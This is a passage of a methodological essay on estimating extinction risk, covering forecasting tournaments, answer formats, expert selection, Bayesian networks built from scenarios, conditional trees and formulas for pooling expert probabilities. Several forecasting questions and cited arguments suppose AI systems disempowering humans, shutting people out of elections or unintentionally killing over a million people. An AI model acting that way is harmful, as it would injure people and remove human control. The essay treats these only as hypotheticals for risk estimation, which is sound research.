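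Both groups underestimated progress in AI. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which the experts had given a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across four such benchmarks, the experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50.

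The institute also checked whether forecasters who were more accurate on the short-range questions gave higher or lower estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, so accuracy on those questions is almost no help in deciding which group to believe about extinction.

The errors about AI count against the superforecasters' view of how fast it will advance. It is less clear how much they should change the superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk, which also depends on how dangerous advanced AI would be. If correcting for the speed of progress doubled that estimate from 0.38% to 0.76%, it would still be about a quarter of the experts' 3%. Most of the gap would then come from disagreement about the danger, which benchmark scores don't measure.

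Another reason to be cautious about these scores is that expecting things to stay as they are can earn an excellent short-range score and still be useless for estimating extinction risk. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Applied to extinction, the no-change rule gives a probability of zero.

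Skill at predicting other people's forecasts is not a clear sign of insight either. The participants who predicted best gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. But people often assume that others think as they do, so someone with a low estimate tends to score well in a group where most estimates are low.

The median of the participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts. This supports asking many people, but it is not evidence about extinction itself. The next questions resolve in 2030, when the institute can check whether forecasters who do well over five to eight years hold different views of the long-term risks.

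The institute has also turned to expert panels on AI. Some are longitudinal, questioning the same people repeatedly to see whether their views change as evidence arrives. It has also asked panels of experts and skilled forecasters how AI affects biological and cyber risks. Superforecasters and experts have so far tended to agree fairly well on these narrower subjects.

### Percentages or odds

The format in which people answer can affect their estimates more than anything a panel does. Alongside the tournament, the organisers surveyed 912 college graduates. When the graduates answered in percentages, their median estimate was 5% for extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

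In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample first saw ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). They then filled in the X in "1 in X". The median for extinction fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000. For AI it fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000.

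The respondents got both a new format and a set of examples, some with tiny probabilities. One reader of the results proposed separating the effects of these changes by giving one group percentages with very small examples, and another group odds with larger ones. Until someone runs a test like that, it is unclear how much of the enormous combined effect was due to the odds.

Neither answer looks like a settled belief. The second is far below the 1 in 120,000 chance that Ord gives of a kilometre-wide asteroid hitting Earth this century, though such an impact might leave survivors. Other surveys do get very low answers. *The case for reducing existential risks*, by 80,000 Hours, cites a survey by the social scientist Spencer Greenberg in which more than 30% of Americans put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1 in 10 million.

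An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, thought the format probably affected the tournament's participants less, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. This is plausible, but the effect could still be large. If asking for odds lowered the superforecasters' answers by a factor of only 1,000, their 1% would become 1 in 100,000.

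*Variation in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the tournament's forecasts, found that between 3% and 6% of the answers to four extinction questions were exactly zero, and that most of these came from superforecasters. By Bayes' rule, no evidence can raise a probability of zero, so a person who means "negligible" should give a small number instead.

This is a serious problem for Bayesian networks, which may multiply several small probabilities. If the format lowers each of three factors tenfold, their product falls a thousandfold. Karger and colleagues had proposed exercises in simulated worlds to give forecasters practice with probabilities below 1%. After the tournament, *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* still listed better methods for such forecasts among the topics the institute wanted to study. An organiser can show every answer in both forms,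 so that someone who types 0.1% also sees "1 in 1,000". The organiser can also ask half the panel in each format to measure the difference.

### Who counts as an expert

Nobody has a track record of predicting extinctions, so organisers have to choose experts by other criteria. The tournament's recruitment call, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, invited people who had studied existential risk "formally or informally" and could spare at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks. It offered between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. Two analysts then classified the applicants by their publications and work history, and a third settled their disagreements.

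The organisers acknowledged that the experts were not a representative sample of their fields. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has done much to promote work on existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts (51%) dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One commenter suggested that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, and proposed comparing them with academics from unrelated fields who were willing to give as much time.

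People often study a danger because they already think it is large. Someone who considers extinction from AI absurd is unlikely to spend a career on it, so a panel of specialists may give high estimates partly because of who chose to enter the field. Selection could bias superforecasters toward low estimates, since they earned their title on short-range questions, where predicting little change is often correct. Beard and colleagues warn that the choice of experts can turn a survey into a self-fulfilling prophecy. They add that in close-knit fields even anonymous answers may not be independent.

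Whether a model uses the experts' or the superforecasters' numbers can decide a policy question. Clancy asked whether society should speed up science if this also brings more dangerous biotechnology. With the experts' numbers, one version of his model implies that faster science is a mistake for anyone who values the future at more than 100 years of present welfare. With the superforecasters' numbers, only someone who places an extremely high value on the long-run future would object. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, but he treats the tournament's results as the best forecasts available, not as proof that either group is right.

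A Bayesian network makes it somewhat easier to choose experts, because most of its tables are not about extinction. A crop scientist can estimate harvests under a darkened sun, and an epidemiologist can estimate how a disease would spread among hungry people. Neither needs to have chosen their career because of a belief about human extinction. Someone still has to fill in the final table, which gives the chance that nobody survives. Organisers could ask both specialists and generalists to do this and report the two results separately.

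## How scenarios are turned into a network

Experts can fill in a network's tables only after someone has chosen the variables and drawn the arrows. For human extinction, most of the material for these choices comes from scenarios. A scenario describes particular events in ordinary language, and the modeller has to turn them into variables that could also have taken other values. Researchers do not agree on how to do this. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, draw on a workshop of 22 experts. They found no consensus on whether fault trees, Bayesian networks or other diagrams suit a given class of AI risk, and they warn that the structure is hard to change later.

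### Coding a story

Here is an invented story that fits the sunlight network. In 2061 a volcano in Indonesia throws so much sulphur into the upper atmosphere that harvests fail worldwide for three years. Argentina and Canada still have grain but close their ports to protect their supplies. Refugees crowd into the cities that have food, and a new influenza spreads among them. A few groups hold out on Pacific islands until the last of their members dies in 2094.

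A modeller can turn stories like this into a network in six steps:

1. Mark every event that could have turned out differently.
2. Group the events into variables, and give each variable states that an outsider could check.
3. Draw an arrow between two variables wherever a change in one would directly change the probability of the other.
4. Code further stories with the same variables, adding a new variable only where none of the existing ones fits.
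5. Fill in the tables, including the rows that no story describes.
6. Find the combinations that contribute most to the risk, and write them out as stories again.

After coding, the volcano story looks like this:

| In the story | In the network |
|---|---|
| The volcano dims the sun and harvests fail | Loss of sunlight: true |
| Argentina and Canada close their ports | Food cooperation: fails |
| Influenza spreads through crowded cities | Second disaster: true |
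| The last islander dies in 2094 | Extinction by the end of the century: true |
| Indonesia, the refugees, the islands, the dates | No variable |

The modeller drops the details in the last row because each would push the probability towards zero. This leaves a class of futures with a probability of 10% × 50% × 30% × 2%, or 0.03%.

The second step consists mostly of defining the variables precisely. "Food cooperation holds" could become "in the two years after sunlight falls, grain exporters keep selling at least half of their usual share of the harvest abroad". *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes how question writers did this for warning signs of extinction caused by AI. One sign was that AI systems shut people out of ordinary civic and economic life. The final version counts as true if, for example, AI systems in some country stop at least 5% of voting-age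 citizens from taking part in a national election by 2030. The writers checked whether each draft included events the expert hadn't meant or excluded events the expert had. They also changed thresholds that made an event almost certain or almost impossible. This makes a forecast more informative, but it can move the variable away from the original idea.

An example for the fourth step is a story in which a nuclear war darkens the sky, countries go on sharing food, and a pandemic kills the weakened survivors. The same four variables describe this story, but cooperation is in its other state. The network counts each combination of states once, however many stories include it, so overlapping stories no longer inflate the total as they did when we added up scenario probabilities. This works only if the words mean the same thing in both stories. If smoke from the war lasts ten years and the volcanic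 haze lasts three, "loss of sunlight" covers two conditions that differ in ways that matter for survival, and the modeller should split it into two states. A shared vocabulary would help. Jackson and colleagues point to MITRE ATT&CK, which provides one for the steps of a cyberattack, but find no equivalent for chemical and biological weapons or for loss of control over AI.

The two stories touch only some rows of the tables, and they leave open how probable even those are, so experts have to supply the numbers. The modeller can then rank the routes by their share of the extinction risk:

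| Route after a loss of sunlight | Share of the extinction risk |
|---|---|
| Cooperation fails, second disaster | 89% |
| Cooperation fails, no second disaster | 10% |
| Cooperation holds, second disaster | 1% |

The volcano scenario follows the main route through the network, while the nuclear scenario follows one that hardly matters. A reader could not have guessed this from how vivid the two scenarios are.

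Writing the routes out again also helps check the tables. The 10% route requires everyone to die in a long famine without any further disaster. If nobody can describe how that would happen, the experts should reconsider the 0.1% they entered for it, but they should not delete it for that reason alone, because people are poor at imagining causes that nobody has listed for them.

### Stories with feedback

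A Bayesian network cannot contain loops, but the events in a scenario can form one. For example, a loss of sunlight could lead countries to hoard food, their hungry neighbours could attack them, and smoke from burning cities could block out more of the sun. The arrows would then run from sunlight to cooperation, from cooperation to war, and from war back to sunlight.

This is because tables in a loop can contradict each other. For example, suppose war has a 50% chance if sunlight is lost and no chance otherwise, while sunlight has a 90% chance of being lost if there is a war and a 10% chance if there isn't. Each number looks reasonable alone, but multiplying the table entries for the four combinations of war and sunlight, as the network's formula requires, gives 45%, 5%, 0% and 90%, which add up to 140% instead of 100%.

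The repair is to copy the variables for successive periods. War in one period then affects sunlight in the next, and every arrow points forward in time. To continue with invented numbers, suppose sunlight has been lost in the first period and cooperation has its usual 50% chance of failing. War follows in 20% of cases if cooperation fails and in 2% if it holds. A further loss of sunlight in the second period has a 40% chance after a war and a 5% chance without one. If cooperation fails, the chance of a further loss is

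0.20 × 0.40 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 12%,

and if cooperation holds it is 5.7%. Hoarding therefore doubles the chance of a second darkening, an effect that the original network could not represent.

The price is a much larger set of tables. Without time periods and war, the network had 13 rows, and the experts had to supply only seven numbers because nobody died out without a loss of sunlight. With periods, it needs at least these:

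| Variable | Rows in the first period | Parents in a later period | Rows in a later period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of sunlight | 1 | Earlier loss, earlier war | 4 |
| Food cooperation | 2 | Loss of sunlight, earlier cooperation | 4 |
| War | 2 | Cooperation, earlier war | 4 |
| Second disaster | 2 | Cooperation, earlier second disaster | 4 |
| Extinction, if anyone is still alive | 8 | Sunlight, cooperation, second disaster | 8 |
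| Total | 15 | | 24 |

Ten periods need 39 numbers if the same tables hold in every period after the first, but 231 if each period needs its own tables because conditions change, for example as stores run down or governments learn. Even with 231 numbers, the network assumes that people who have lived through three famines are no easier to wipe out than people in their first. Accounting for whether sunlight was also lost in the previous period adds another parent to the extinction node, which doubles its table again.

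The modeller must also choose the length of each period. Hoarding could lead to war within weeks, while smoke may stay in the air for years. With yearly periods, the model can't represent the loop happening twice in one year, but monthly periods need twelve times as many copies.

Jackson and colleagues face the same problem in models of cyberattacks, where attackers and defenders adapt to each other. They think time can be included in the network, but that doing so substantially increases the number of inputs and the uncertainty. One alternative is to keep a static model and rebuild it often, though participants in their workshop doubted that the field has the resources to do this. Another is agent-based modelling, in which a computer simulates the actions and interactions of many decision-makers.

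A modeller does not need to copy the variables for every year of the century. In the example, a second darkening has a chance of about 9%, and if each round is as likely as the last, a third in a row has a chance below 1%. The modeller can calculate the extinction risk with two periods, then with three, and stop adding periods when the result hardly changes. The decision to stop has to depend on the extinction risk and not only on how often the loop repeats, because a third darkening, though rare, may be so much deadlier than a second that it still adds noticeably to the risk.

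### What gets lost in translation

Time periods repair one fault in the translation. Several others remain, and only some of them have a remedy.

A story follows one path, while a network spreads probability over every combination of states. This is mostly a gain, because someone has to ask what would have happened if Canada had kept its ports open. But nobody has thought much about the rows of the probability tables that no story covers, and their numbers count as much as the others. The experts can address this by writing a short story for each row that strongly affects the result. In the sensitivity analysis of the sunlight network, the row with cooperation and a second disaster barely affected the result, so the experts could skip the story for that row.

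One story can also fit several networks. In the volcano story, the ports close and then influenza breaks out. The closures may have caused the outbreak by driving refugees into the cities, or hunger may have caused both separately. If hunger caused both, the second disaster no longer depends on cooperation, and the extinction risk is a third lower, as in the earlier calculation. The modeller can ask the story's author whether influenza would have spread with the ports open, or have two people turn the story into a network independently. If they draw different arrows, the modeller can calculate the risk both ways to see how much the difference changes the result, but this won't show which network is right.

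Turning a scenario into a network replaces vague words with sharply defined states. Under the definition above, exporters who sell 51% of their usual share are cooperating and exporters who sell 49% are not, though the famine is the same. Adding a middle state makes this jump smaller but increases the extinction table from 8 rows to 12. The experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop were sceptical about adding detail where data are poor, because it can give a false sense of accuracy. Here two states are probably enough unless the experts think partial cooperation would lead to a very different death toll.

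The reasons people act are harder to represent in a network. Canada might close its ports because it fears riots at home, or because it expects Argentina to close its own. In the second case, a promise from Argentina might reopen them, so the difference matters to a government planning for famine. The network contains only a probability that cooperation fails. A modeller can add a node for what Canada expects, but Argentina's decision also depends on what it expects of Canada. Copying the variables by period does not break this loop, because both countries may decide on the same day. An agent-based model suits the problem better, and its results could fill one table of the network.

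I know of no real remedy for kinds of event that nobody has imagined; we can only allow for them in the residual. A writer can add a new weapon, or a way of growing food without sunlight, to a scenario in one sentence, but adding it to a network takes a node, arrows and new rows in every table it affects. Until someone adds these, the calculation leaves the event out. Jackson and colleagues report the view that many current risk models may in effect give lower bounds for this reason. That holds only for missing dangers, because a model that leaves out ways of surviving will overestimate the risk.

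### Other bridges between stories and numbers

Researchers have tried several other ways of connecting stories with calculations:

| Method | Input | Procedure | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence modelling | A simple causal model of extinction | Scan existing knowledge for anything that affects its parts | A map of causes, without probabilities |
| Possible-worlds modelling | Many paths to extinction | Aggregate the risk over them by computer | A probability |
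| Cross-impact balances | Scores for how each state of one factor affects the states of others | Search for combinations that support themselves | A few consistent scenarios, without probabilities |
| Story and simulation | Storylines written by a panel | Run computer models on them, then revise the stories | Stories with matching numbers, usually without probabilities |
| Conditional trees | Interviews with experts | Name events that would change an estimate, then forecast them | Questions and a small tree of probabilities |

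In 2012, Tonn and Stiefel used the kind of scan described in the first row to collect factors that threaten various species with extinction. Rowe and Beard think the approach is fruitful for anyone who considers it inappropriate to put a number on an unprecedented event, but it doesn't help compare the sizes of two risks. Rowe and Beard also describe influence diagrams, which may contain two-way arrows and loops but don't show how strong each influence is. Such a diagram can represent the story of hoarding and war as it stands, so it makes a good first draft. The modeller can unroll it into periods once the people who wrote the stories agree that it is right.

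In a simple form of possible-worlds modelling, a computer would run through the sunlight network many times, drawing each event at random. At a risk of 0.034%, a million simulated worlds would contain about 340 extinctions, while a thousand would most likely contain none. The need for so many runs is one reason the method takes so much computing. A simulation that steps through time can handle loops, but it needs the same conditional probabilities as a network, so it doesn't save the experts any work.

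In cross-impact balance analysis, the analyst lists factors, each with a few possible states, and experts score how strongly each state promotes or hinders the states of the other factors. The method doesn't need probabilities or copied variables. A scenario consists of one state for every factor. It is consistent if, for each factor, no other state would get a higher total score from the rest of the scenario. An example in Weimer-Jehle's *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (2009) has five factors with three states each, which allow 243 scenarios, and only two of them are consistent.

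This method handles the loop of hoarding and war easily. Suppose dim sunlight promotes hoarding, hoarding promotes war and war promotes dim sunlight, while normal sunlight, open trade and peace promote each other with the same strength. Of the eight possible scenarios, only the two in which everything goes well or everything goes badly are consistent. The analyst can also start from a mixed scenario and repeatedly switch every factor to the state that the others favour. Dim sunlight with open trade and peace then leads to hoarding, which leads to war, which leads back to dim sunlight. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) says that repeated switching generally ends in a fixed scenario or a small cycle.

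However, selecting scenarios for consistency can miss the most dangerous ones, because a dangerous outcome may not be the one that the rest of the scenario favours most. In the sunlight network, a second disaster has only a 30% chance even after cooperation fails. If the scores followed those probabilities, "no second disaster" would always score higher, and the consistent scenarios would never include the route with 89% of the extinction risk. The 2026 study adds random shocks to the scores, so that each run gives one linked series of scenarios from 2025 to 2050. Shocks could make improbable routes appear, but how often they did would depend on the size of the shocks the analyst chose. *An approach to extend Cross-Impact Balance method in multiple timespans* (2023) extends the method to several periods.

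Environmental scientists often use the story-and-simulation approach. A panel writes storylines about, say, water use in a region, specialists translate them into inputs such as population and rainfall, and computer models calculate the consequences. If the models show that a river would run dry in a storyline where farming flourishes, the panel rewrites the storyline. Existing models of climate and crops could test whether a famine in an extinction storyline is physically possible, but no comparable model predicts whether the last few thousand people would survive.

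Forecasters can supply some of the estimates where no model exists. Metaculus and FLI (the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from advanced technology) began with four scenarios set in 2030 and put forecasting questions to a workshop of about 20 people. On average, only five or six of them answered each question, and the organisers warn against treating the forecasts as authoritative.

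### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute's conditional trees start from a person's estimate of the final outcome and work back to the events that would change it. McCaslin and colleagues describe a tree as a simplified Bayesian network. They interviewed 21 experts, most of whom worked on risks from AI, and three superforecasters, for about an hour each:

1. The interviewer explained the method, which took about ten minutes, and asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100.
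2. The interviewee named events that might happen by successive dates, such as 2030, 2050 and 2070, and would greatly change that estimate. Each event had to have at least a 10% chance, in some cases on the assumption that an earlier event in the tree had happened.
3. The interviewee chose a few of the events and gave a new probability of extinction for the case in which each one happened.
4. The question writers turned the events into 75 questions with definite answers.

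Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question so that the researchers could shortlist the promising ones. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question, and 11 experts answered some of the same questions.

McCaslin and colleagues scored each question by how much its answer would change a person's estimate of extinction on average. They call this the value of information, but it measures a change in belief, whereas the earlier funding example measured an improvement in a decision. A question about an event that would multiply someone's estimate by 100 scores low if that person is nearly certain the event won't happen. The survey also checked that the answers were coherent. Someone who gives extinction a 1% chance and an event a 50% chance cannot coherently put the risk of extinction after that event above 2%, because a 50% chance of a 2% risk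 already accounts for the whole 1%.

The superforecasters found the new questions about 2030 nine times as informative, on average, as popular questions about AI from forecasting platforms. For questions about 2050 to 2070, the factor was eleven, but that difference was not statistically significant. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison somewhat favours the new method, since the platforms don't select questions for how informative they are about extinction. Even the best question reduced the superforecasters' uncertainty by only about 6%.

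With so few participants, one person could decide a ranking. The top question for 2030 was about AI systems shutting people out of civic and economic life. Much of its score among superforecasters came from one who gave the event a 0.5% chance but would have raised their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. None of the differences between individual questions was significant.

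A network needs estimates for combinations of events, because two events together may change the risk by more or less than their separate effects suggest. The researchers gave the superforecasters four possible warning signs and asked about all sixteen combinations of these happening or not happening. Seven replied, and their average estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was 0.94%. They estimated that the risk would be 10.7 times as high if all four events happened and 0.3 times as high if none did.

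One of the events was that experts consider extinction-level pathogens feasible soon and at low cost. Another was that AI systems unintentionally kill more than a million people without an effective response. The superforecasters gave a 2.82% chance that both would happen, and a 6.21% risk of extinction if they did. Multiplying these gives 0.18 percentage points, less than a fifth of the total extinction risk of 0.94%. So the most alarming branch on a diagram doesn't necessarily account for most of the risk.

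The same group had given an average of 0.25% in the main survey some months earlier. Since then, one participant had raised their estimate from 1% to 4.2% and another from 0.1% to 0.4%, while the other five had kept theirs the same. McCaslin and colleagues say that recent events or thinking through the scenarios may have caused the increases. If thinking through the scenarios was the cause, splitting the future into combinations may itself raise people's estimates, as the experiments on unpacking suggest.

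The experts never answered the questions about combinations of events. A diagram of their views shows three events in a row. Each event by itself would raise their average estimate of 17%, by factors of 1.9, 1.4 and 1.5 respectively, but the survey doesn't support multiplying all three factors to get a risk of 68%.

The links also don't have to be causal. One question was whether there would still be no "aligned" AGI by 2070, meaning an AI system with broad human-like abilities that also does well on tests of safety. If the answer were yes, the experts would raise their estimate of extinction risk by half and the superforecasters would lower theirs by a fifth, perhaps because the superforecasters took a yes as a sign that no AGI of any kind would exist. Such a link can help update an estimate, but a funder could not use it to choose a programme.

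The method takes a lot of work. McCaslin and colleagues suggest writing only one or two questions per interview and trying language models or paid crowds for some of it. The public can also forecast ten questions in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024). From 2030, when the earliest questions resolve, the researchers hope to check whether people change their estimates as they said they would. This would test how well the trees describe people's beliefs, but not whether those beliefs are accurate.

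### Extracting networks with language models

Coding a long argument by hand is slower still. *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a chapter of a thesis by Valentin Meyer, estimates that an earlier project, MTAIR, needed 200 to 400 hours of expert work to turn each argument about AI into a formal model. Meyer (2025), in *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, presents AMTAIR, a system that uses language models to do this in minutes.

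AMTAIR works in two stages. In the first, a language model rewrites a text as an indented list of claims, in a notation based on ArgDown. ArgDown normally places a claim's supporting evidence beneath it, but Meyer places the claim's causes there. In the second stage, the system adds the possible states of each variable and their probabilities, in an extended notation called BayesDown. A program can then build the network and draw it. Because the list is in readable English, a person can correct the causes before the system adds probabilities.

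Meyer tested the feasibility of the approach by extracting complex written arguments, mainly Joseph Carlsmith's argument that power-seeking AI could cause an existential catastrophe. He reports success, but calls the extraction imperfect and the validation preliminary. Carlsmith's argument is also a favourable case, because it states its premises, probabilities and reasons explicitly. Most extinction stories contain no numbers, so the system has to convert phrases like "war became likely" into probabilities, and that phrase could mean 55% or 90%. Meyer's chapter lists this among the unsolved problems of turning language into formal models.

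An example in the chapter shows how easily errors get in. In it, human disempowerment has a probability of 20%, and existential catastrophe has a probability of 95% if disempowerment occurs and 0.1% if it doesn't. These numbers imply a 19% chance of catastrophe, but the stated figure is 5%. The chapter's summary of Carlsmith has a smaller mismatch, where six probabilities multiply to 6.4% but the stated total is about 5%. Both are illustrations in the text, so they are not evidence about how often AMTAIR itself makes mistakes. A program could catch such errors by recalculating every total from the tables.

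Wrong arrows are harder to catch, because a network can have them even when its arithmetic is correct. A stronger test would have several people code the same texts independently, then compare their arrows and final probabilities with AMTAIR's. The coders would also disagree with each other, and the size of their disagreement would show how much agreement it is reasonable to expect from AMTAIR. If a text's author is alive, an easier check is to show them the network and ask whether it matches what they meant.

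## How answers from different experts and methods are merged

Five experts who fill in the same Bayesian network will usually produce five different estimates of the risk, and a survey or a second model may add more. An analyst who wants a single estimate has to merge them with a formula. The choice of formula matters most when the estimates are far apart, as they often are for extinction.

### Three formulas

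Suppose n experts give the probabilities p₁ to pₙ. Analysts commonly pool them in one of three ways:

- The arithmetic mean is (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n.
- The median is the middle answer, or the average of the middle two if n is even.
- The geometric mean of odds starts by turning each probability into odds, oᵢ = pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ). The pooled odds are o = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), and the pooled probability is o / (1 + o).

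If one expert says 10% and another says 0.1%, the arithmetic mean is 5.05%, which is also the median because there are only two answers. The geometric mean of their odds, 1 to 9 and 1 to 999, is about 1 to 95, or a probability of 1.04%. The gap can be just as large with real forecasts. Worried and sceptical forecasters gave probabilities of 20% and 0.12% for an existential catastrophe from AI. The arithmetic mean of these is 10%, while the geometric mean of odds gives 1.7%.

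The arithmetic mean makes sense if one of the two experts is right and nobody knows which. The risk is then equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%, which averages to 5.05%. A blog post, *Average probabilities, not log odds*, defends the arithmetic mean on this ground and adds that no single unreliable source can move it far. The geometric mean is more sensitive to very low answers. If the second expert says one in a billion instead of 0.1%, the pooled risk falls from 1% to 0.001%. A single answer of zero makes the pooled risk zero whatever the other experts think, and some of the tournament's superforecasters answered zero.

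On the other hand, an extreme answer may come from someone who knows more. If the second expert has inside knowledge, it should matter whether they say 0.1% or 0.01%. The arithmetic mean hardly changes, from 5.05% to 5.005%, while the geometric mean of odds falls from 1.04% to 0.33%. Readers who replied to the post pointed to resolved questions on Metaculus, where the median and the geometric mean of odds have consistently been more accurate than the arithmetic mean. Nobody can run that comparison for extinction. Changing the answer format greatly shifted the public's estimates of very small probabilities, so I would not let one tiny answer dominate the combined estimate. I would use the arithmetic mean unless the experts had shown that they handle such numbers well.

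The median resists outliers too, but it can greatly understate the total risk when experts disagree about how extinction would happen. Suppose three experts all put the total risk at 3%. Each assigns 2.8% to a different route (disease, war or machines) and 0.1% to each of the other two. The median for every route is then 0.1%, and the three medians add up to 0.3%, a tenth of the total that every expert gave. The geometric mean of odds has a milder version of this fault. In the blog post's example, exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the others 25%. The geometric mean of odds gives each event 32.5%, so the three probabilities add up to 97.5% instead of 100%.

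### Averaging the parts or the answers

A worse error comes from merging too early. Let A be that someone builds a superintelligent machine this century, and B that the machine causes human extinction. Two experts answer as follows:

| | P(A) | P(B given A) | Probability of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9% |
| Second expert | 0.1 | 0.9 | 9% |
| Averages of the parts, multiplied | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25% |

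The experts agree on the probability of the outcome, but the merged model gives almost three times their figure. Using the median or the geometric mean of odds doesn't fix this, because both also give 0.5 for each part.

The size of the error depends on whether the same experts give high answers to both questions. The average of the products equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which is positive when high answers to one question go with high answers to the other, and negative when they go with low ones. Here the covariance is −0.16, and 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09. If instead one expert had answered 0.9 to both questions and the other 0.1 to both, their results would be 81% and 1%, which average 41%, but averaging their answers to each question first would still give 25%. This second pattern is probably more common in this field, since tournament participants who gave high estimates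 for one danger tended to give high estimates for the others. If so, averaging the tables will usually make the risk estimate too low.

The simplest remedy is to run each expert's network separately and pool the final answers. This requires every expert to fill in every table, which is impossible if the crop scientist and the epidemiologist each know only their own part. In that case the analyst can average the answers within each table, as long as disagreement in one table is unrelated to disagreement in another, because the covariance is then zero and the error disappears.

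The other remedy is to pool joint distributions, which give a probability for each complete combination of states. Suppose the first expert gives 9% to a machine that causes extinction, 81% to a harmless one and 10% to no machine, while the second gives 9%, 1% and 90%. The averages are 9%, 41% and 50%, so the probability of extinction if someone builds the machine is 9/50, or 18%. Averaging the experts' own estimates of that probability, 10% and 90%, would give 50%. The pooled figure is lower because the first expert thinks the machine is much more likely to be built, which gives that expert's low estimate of the danger more weight.

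Averaging tables has another defect, which is that reversing an arrow can change the result even when the experts' beliefs stay the same. In a two-event example from Pennock and Wellman (2013), *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*, averaging two experts' tables gives a 30% chance that both events happen. If both experts reverse the arrow between the events, averaging their new tables gives 33%. Averaging the joint distributions gives 36% whichever way the arrow points. Pennock and Wellman prove that no formula that works table by table can, all at once, give a result that depends only on what the experts believe, preserve their view when they all agree, and avoid simply copying one expert.

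### What pooling can preserve

Joint distributions can also be merged with the logarithmic pool, which takes the geometric mean of the experts' probabilities for each combination of states, then divides each mean by their total so that the results add up to 1. For a single yes-or-no question, this is the same as taking the geometric mean of odds. With more than two combinations, however, the pool can change a probability that all the experts agree on. In the machine example, both experts give the first combination 9%, but the geometric means are 0.09, 0.09 and 0.30, which total 0.48, so the pooled probability is 0.09 divided by 0.48, or 19%.

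The distortion can also make the risk too low. Suppose two experts each put the risk of extinction at 2%. One assigns 1.9% to disease and 0.1% to machines, and the other does the reverse. The logarithmic pool over the three outcomes (disease, machines and survival) gives a total risk of 0.9%, less than half of either expert's estimate, even though they disagree only about the cause.

The logarithmic pool handles new evidence better than the arithmetic mean because it gives the same answer whether the estimates are updated before or after they are merged. Suppose the experts at 10% and 0.1% both learn something that is ten times as likely if extinction is coming as otherwise. Updating each expert and then taking the arithmetic mean gives 27%, while taking the mean first and then updating gives 35%. The logarithmic pool, which takes the geometric mean of the odds, gives 9.5% in either order.

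| Property | Arithmetic mean of joint distributions | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| Experts who agree on everything keep their view | Yes | Yes |
| Adding up routes before or after pooling gives the same risk | Yes | No |
| Updating before or after pooling gives the same risk | No | Yes |
| Events that all experts consider independent stay independent | No | Only in some networks |

Pennock and Wellman cite proofs by the statistician Christian Genest that no formula can have all of the first three properties unless it always returns one expert's answer. Any formula with the first two is a weighted arithmetic mean, and any formula with the first and third is a logarithmic pool. *Consensus in Motion* (2025) extends the result for arithmetic means to experts who judge only a limited list of propositions, provided the list isn't nested. A list is nested if each proposition implies the next,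 as in "everyone dies", "at least half die" and "at least a tenth die".

The last row of the table is a problem for Bayesian networks, which show independence by leaving out arrows. If one expert gives two events probabilities of 50% and 50%, another gives them 80% and 60%, and both consider the events independent, the averages are 65% and 55%. If the events were independent under these averages, the chance of both would be 35.75%, but averaging the experts' joint distributions gives 36.5%, so the merged network needs an arrow between the events. The logarithmic pool avoids this with two events, but not always when two causes point to the same effect and the experts disagree about the effect's probability table. Keeping the experts' networks separate and averaging their answers avoids the need for a merged network.

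How much these properties matter is debatable. According to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), the statisticians Dennis Lindley, Genest and James Zidek objected that a pooled distribution is nobody's belief, so it need not behave as one person's beliefs should. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) argues that the second property is a fault, because it wastes information about who is reliable. If two professors are asked whether Richard Nixon lives in New Jersey or California, and also whether he is an extraterrestrial, a professor who takes the second idea seriously should lose influence over the first answer as well. An organiser could similarly ask experts about global catastrophe as well as extinction, since anyone who considers extinction more likely than a catastrophe has made a mistake that a question about extinction alone would not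 reveal.

Arguments from accuracy also support different pooling methods. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues for the arithmetic mean in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017). If the experts' probabilities are consistent, then for any other pooled forecast there is an alternative that every expert expects to be more accurate. This holds for every proper scoring rule, a rule under which people expect the best score when they state their real probabilities. But *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) cites a proof by Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden that each such rule has its own pooling method, which gives the largest guaranteed gain over trusting an expert picked at random. An organiser has to decide whether to give more weight to the accuracy that experts expect beforehand, as Pettigrew does, or to a gain that holds however events turn out, as Neyman and Roughgarden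 do.

### When direct and calculated estimates disagree

One person can also give conflicting estimates. An expert might directly estimate extinction risk at 2%, while their answers to the questions in a Bayesian network imply 0.2%. *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments* (Lindley, Tversky and Brown, 1978) applies Bayesian methods to such conflicts.

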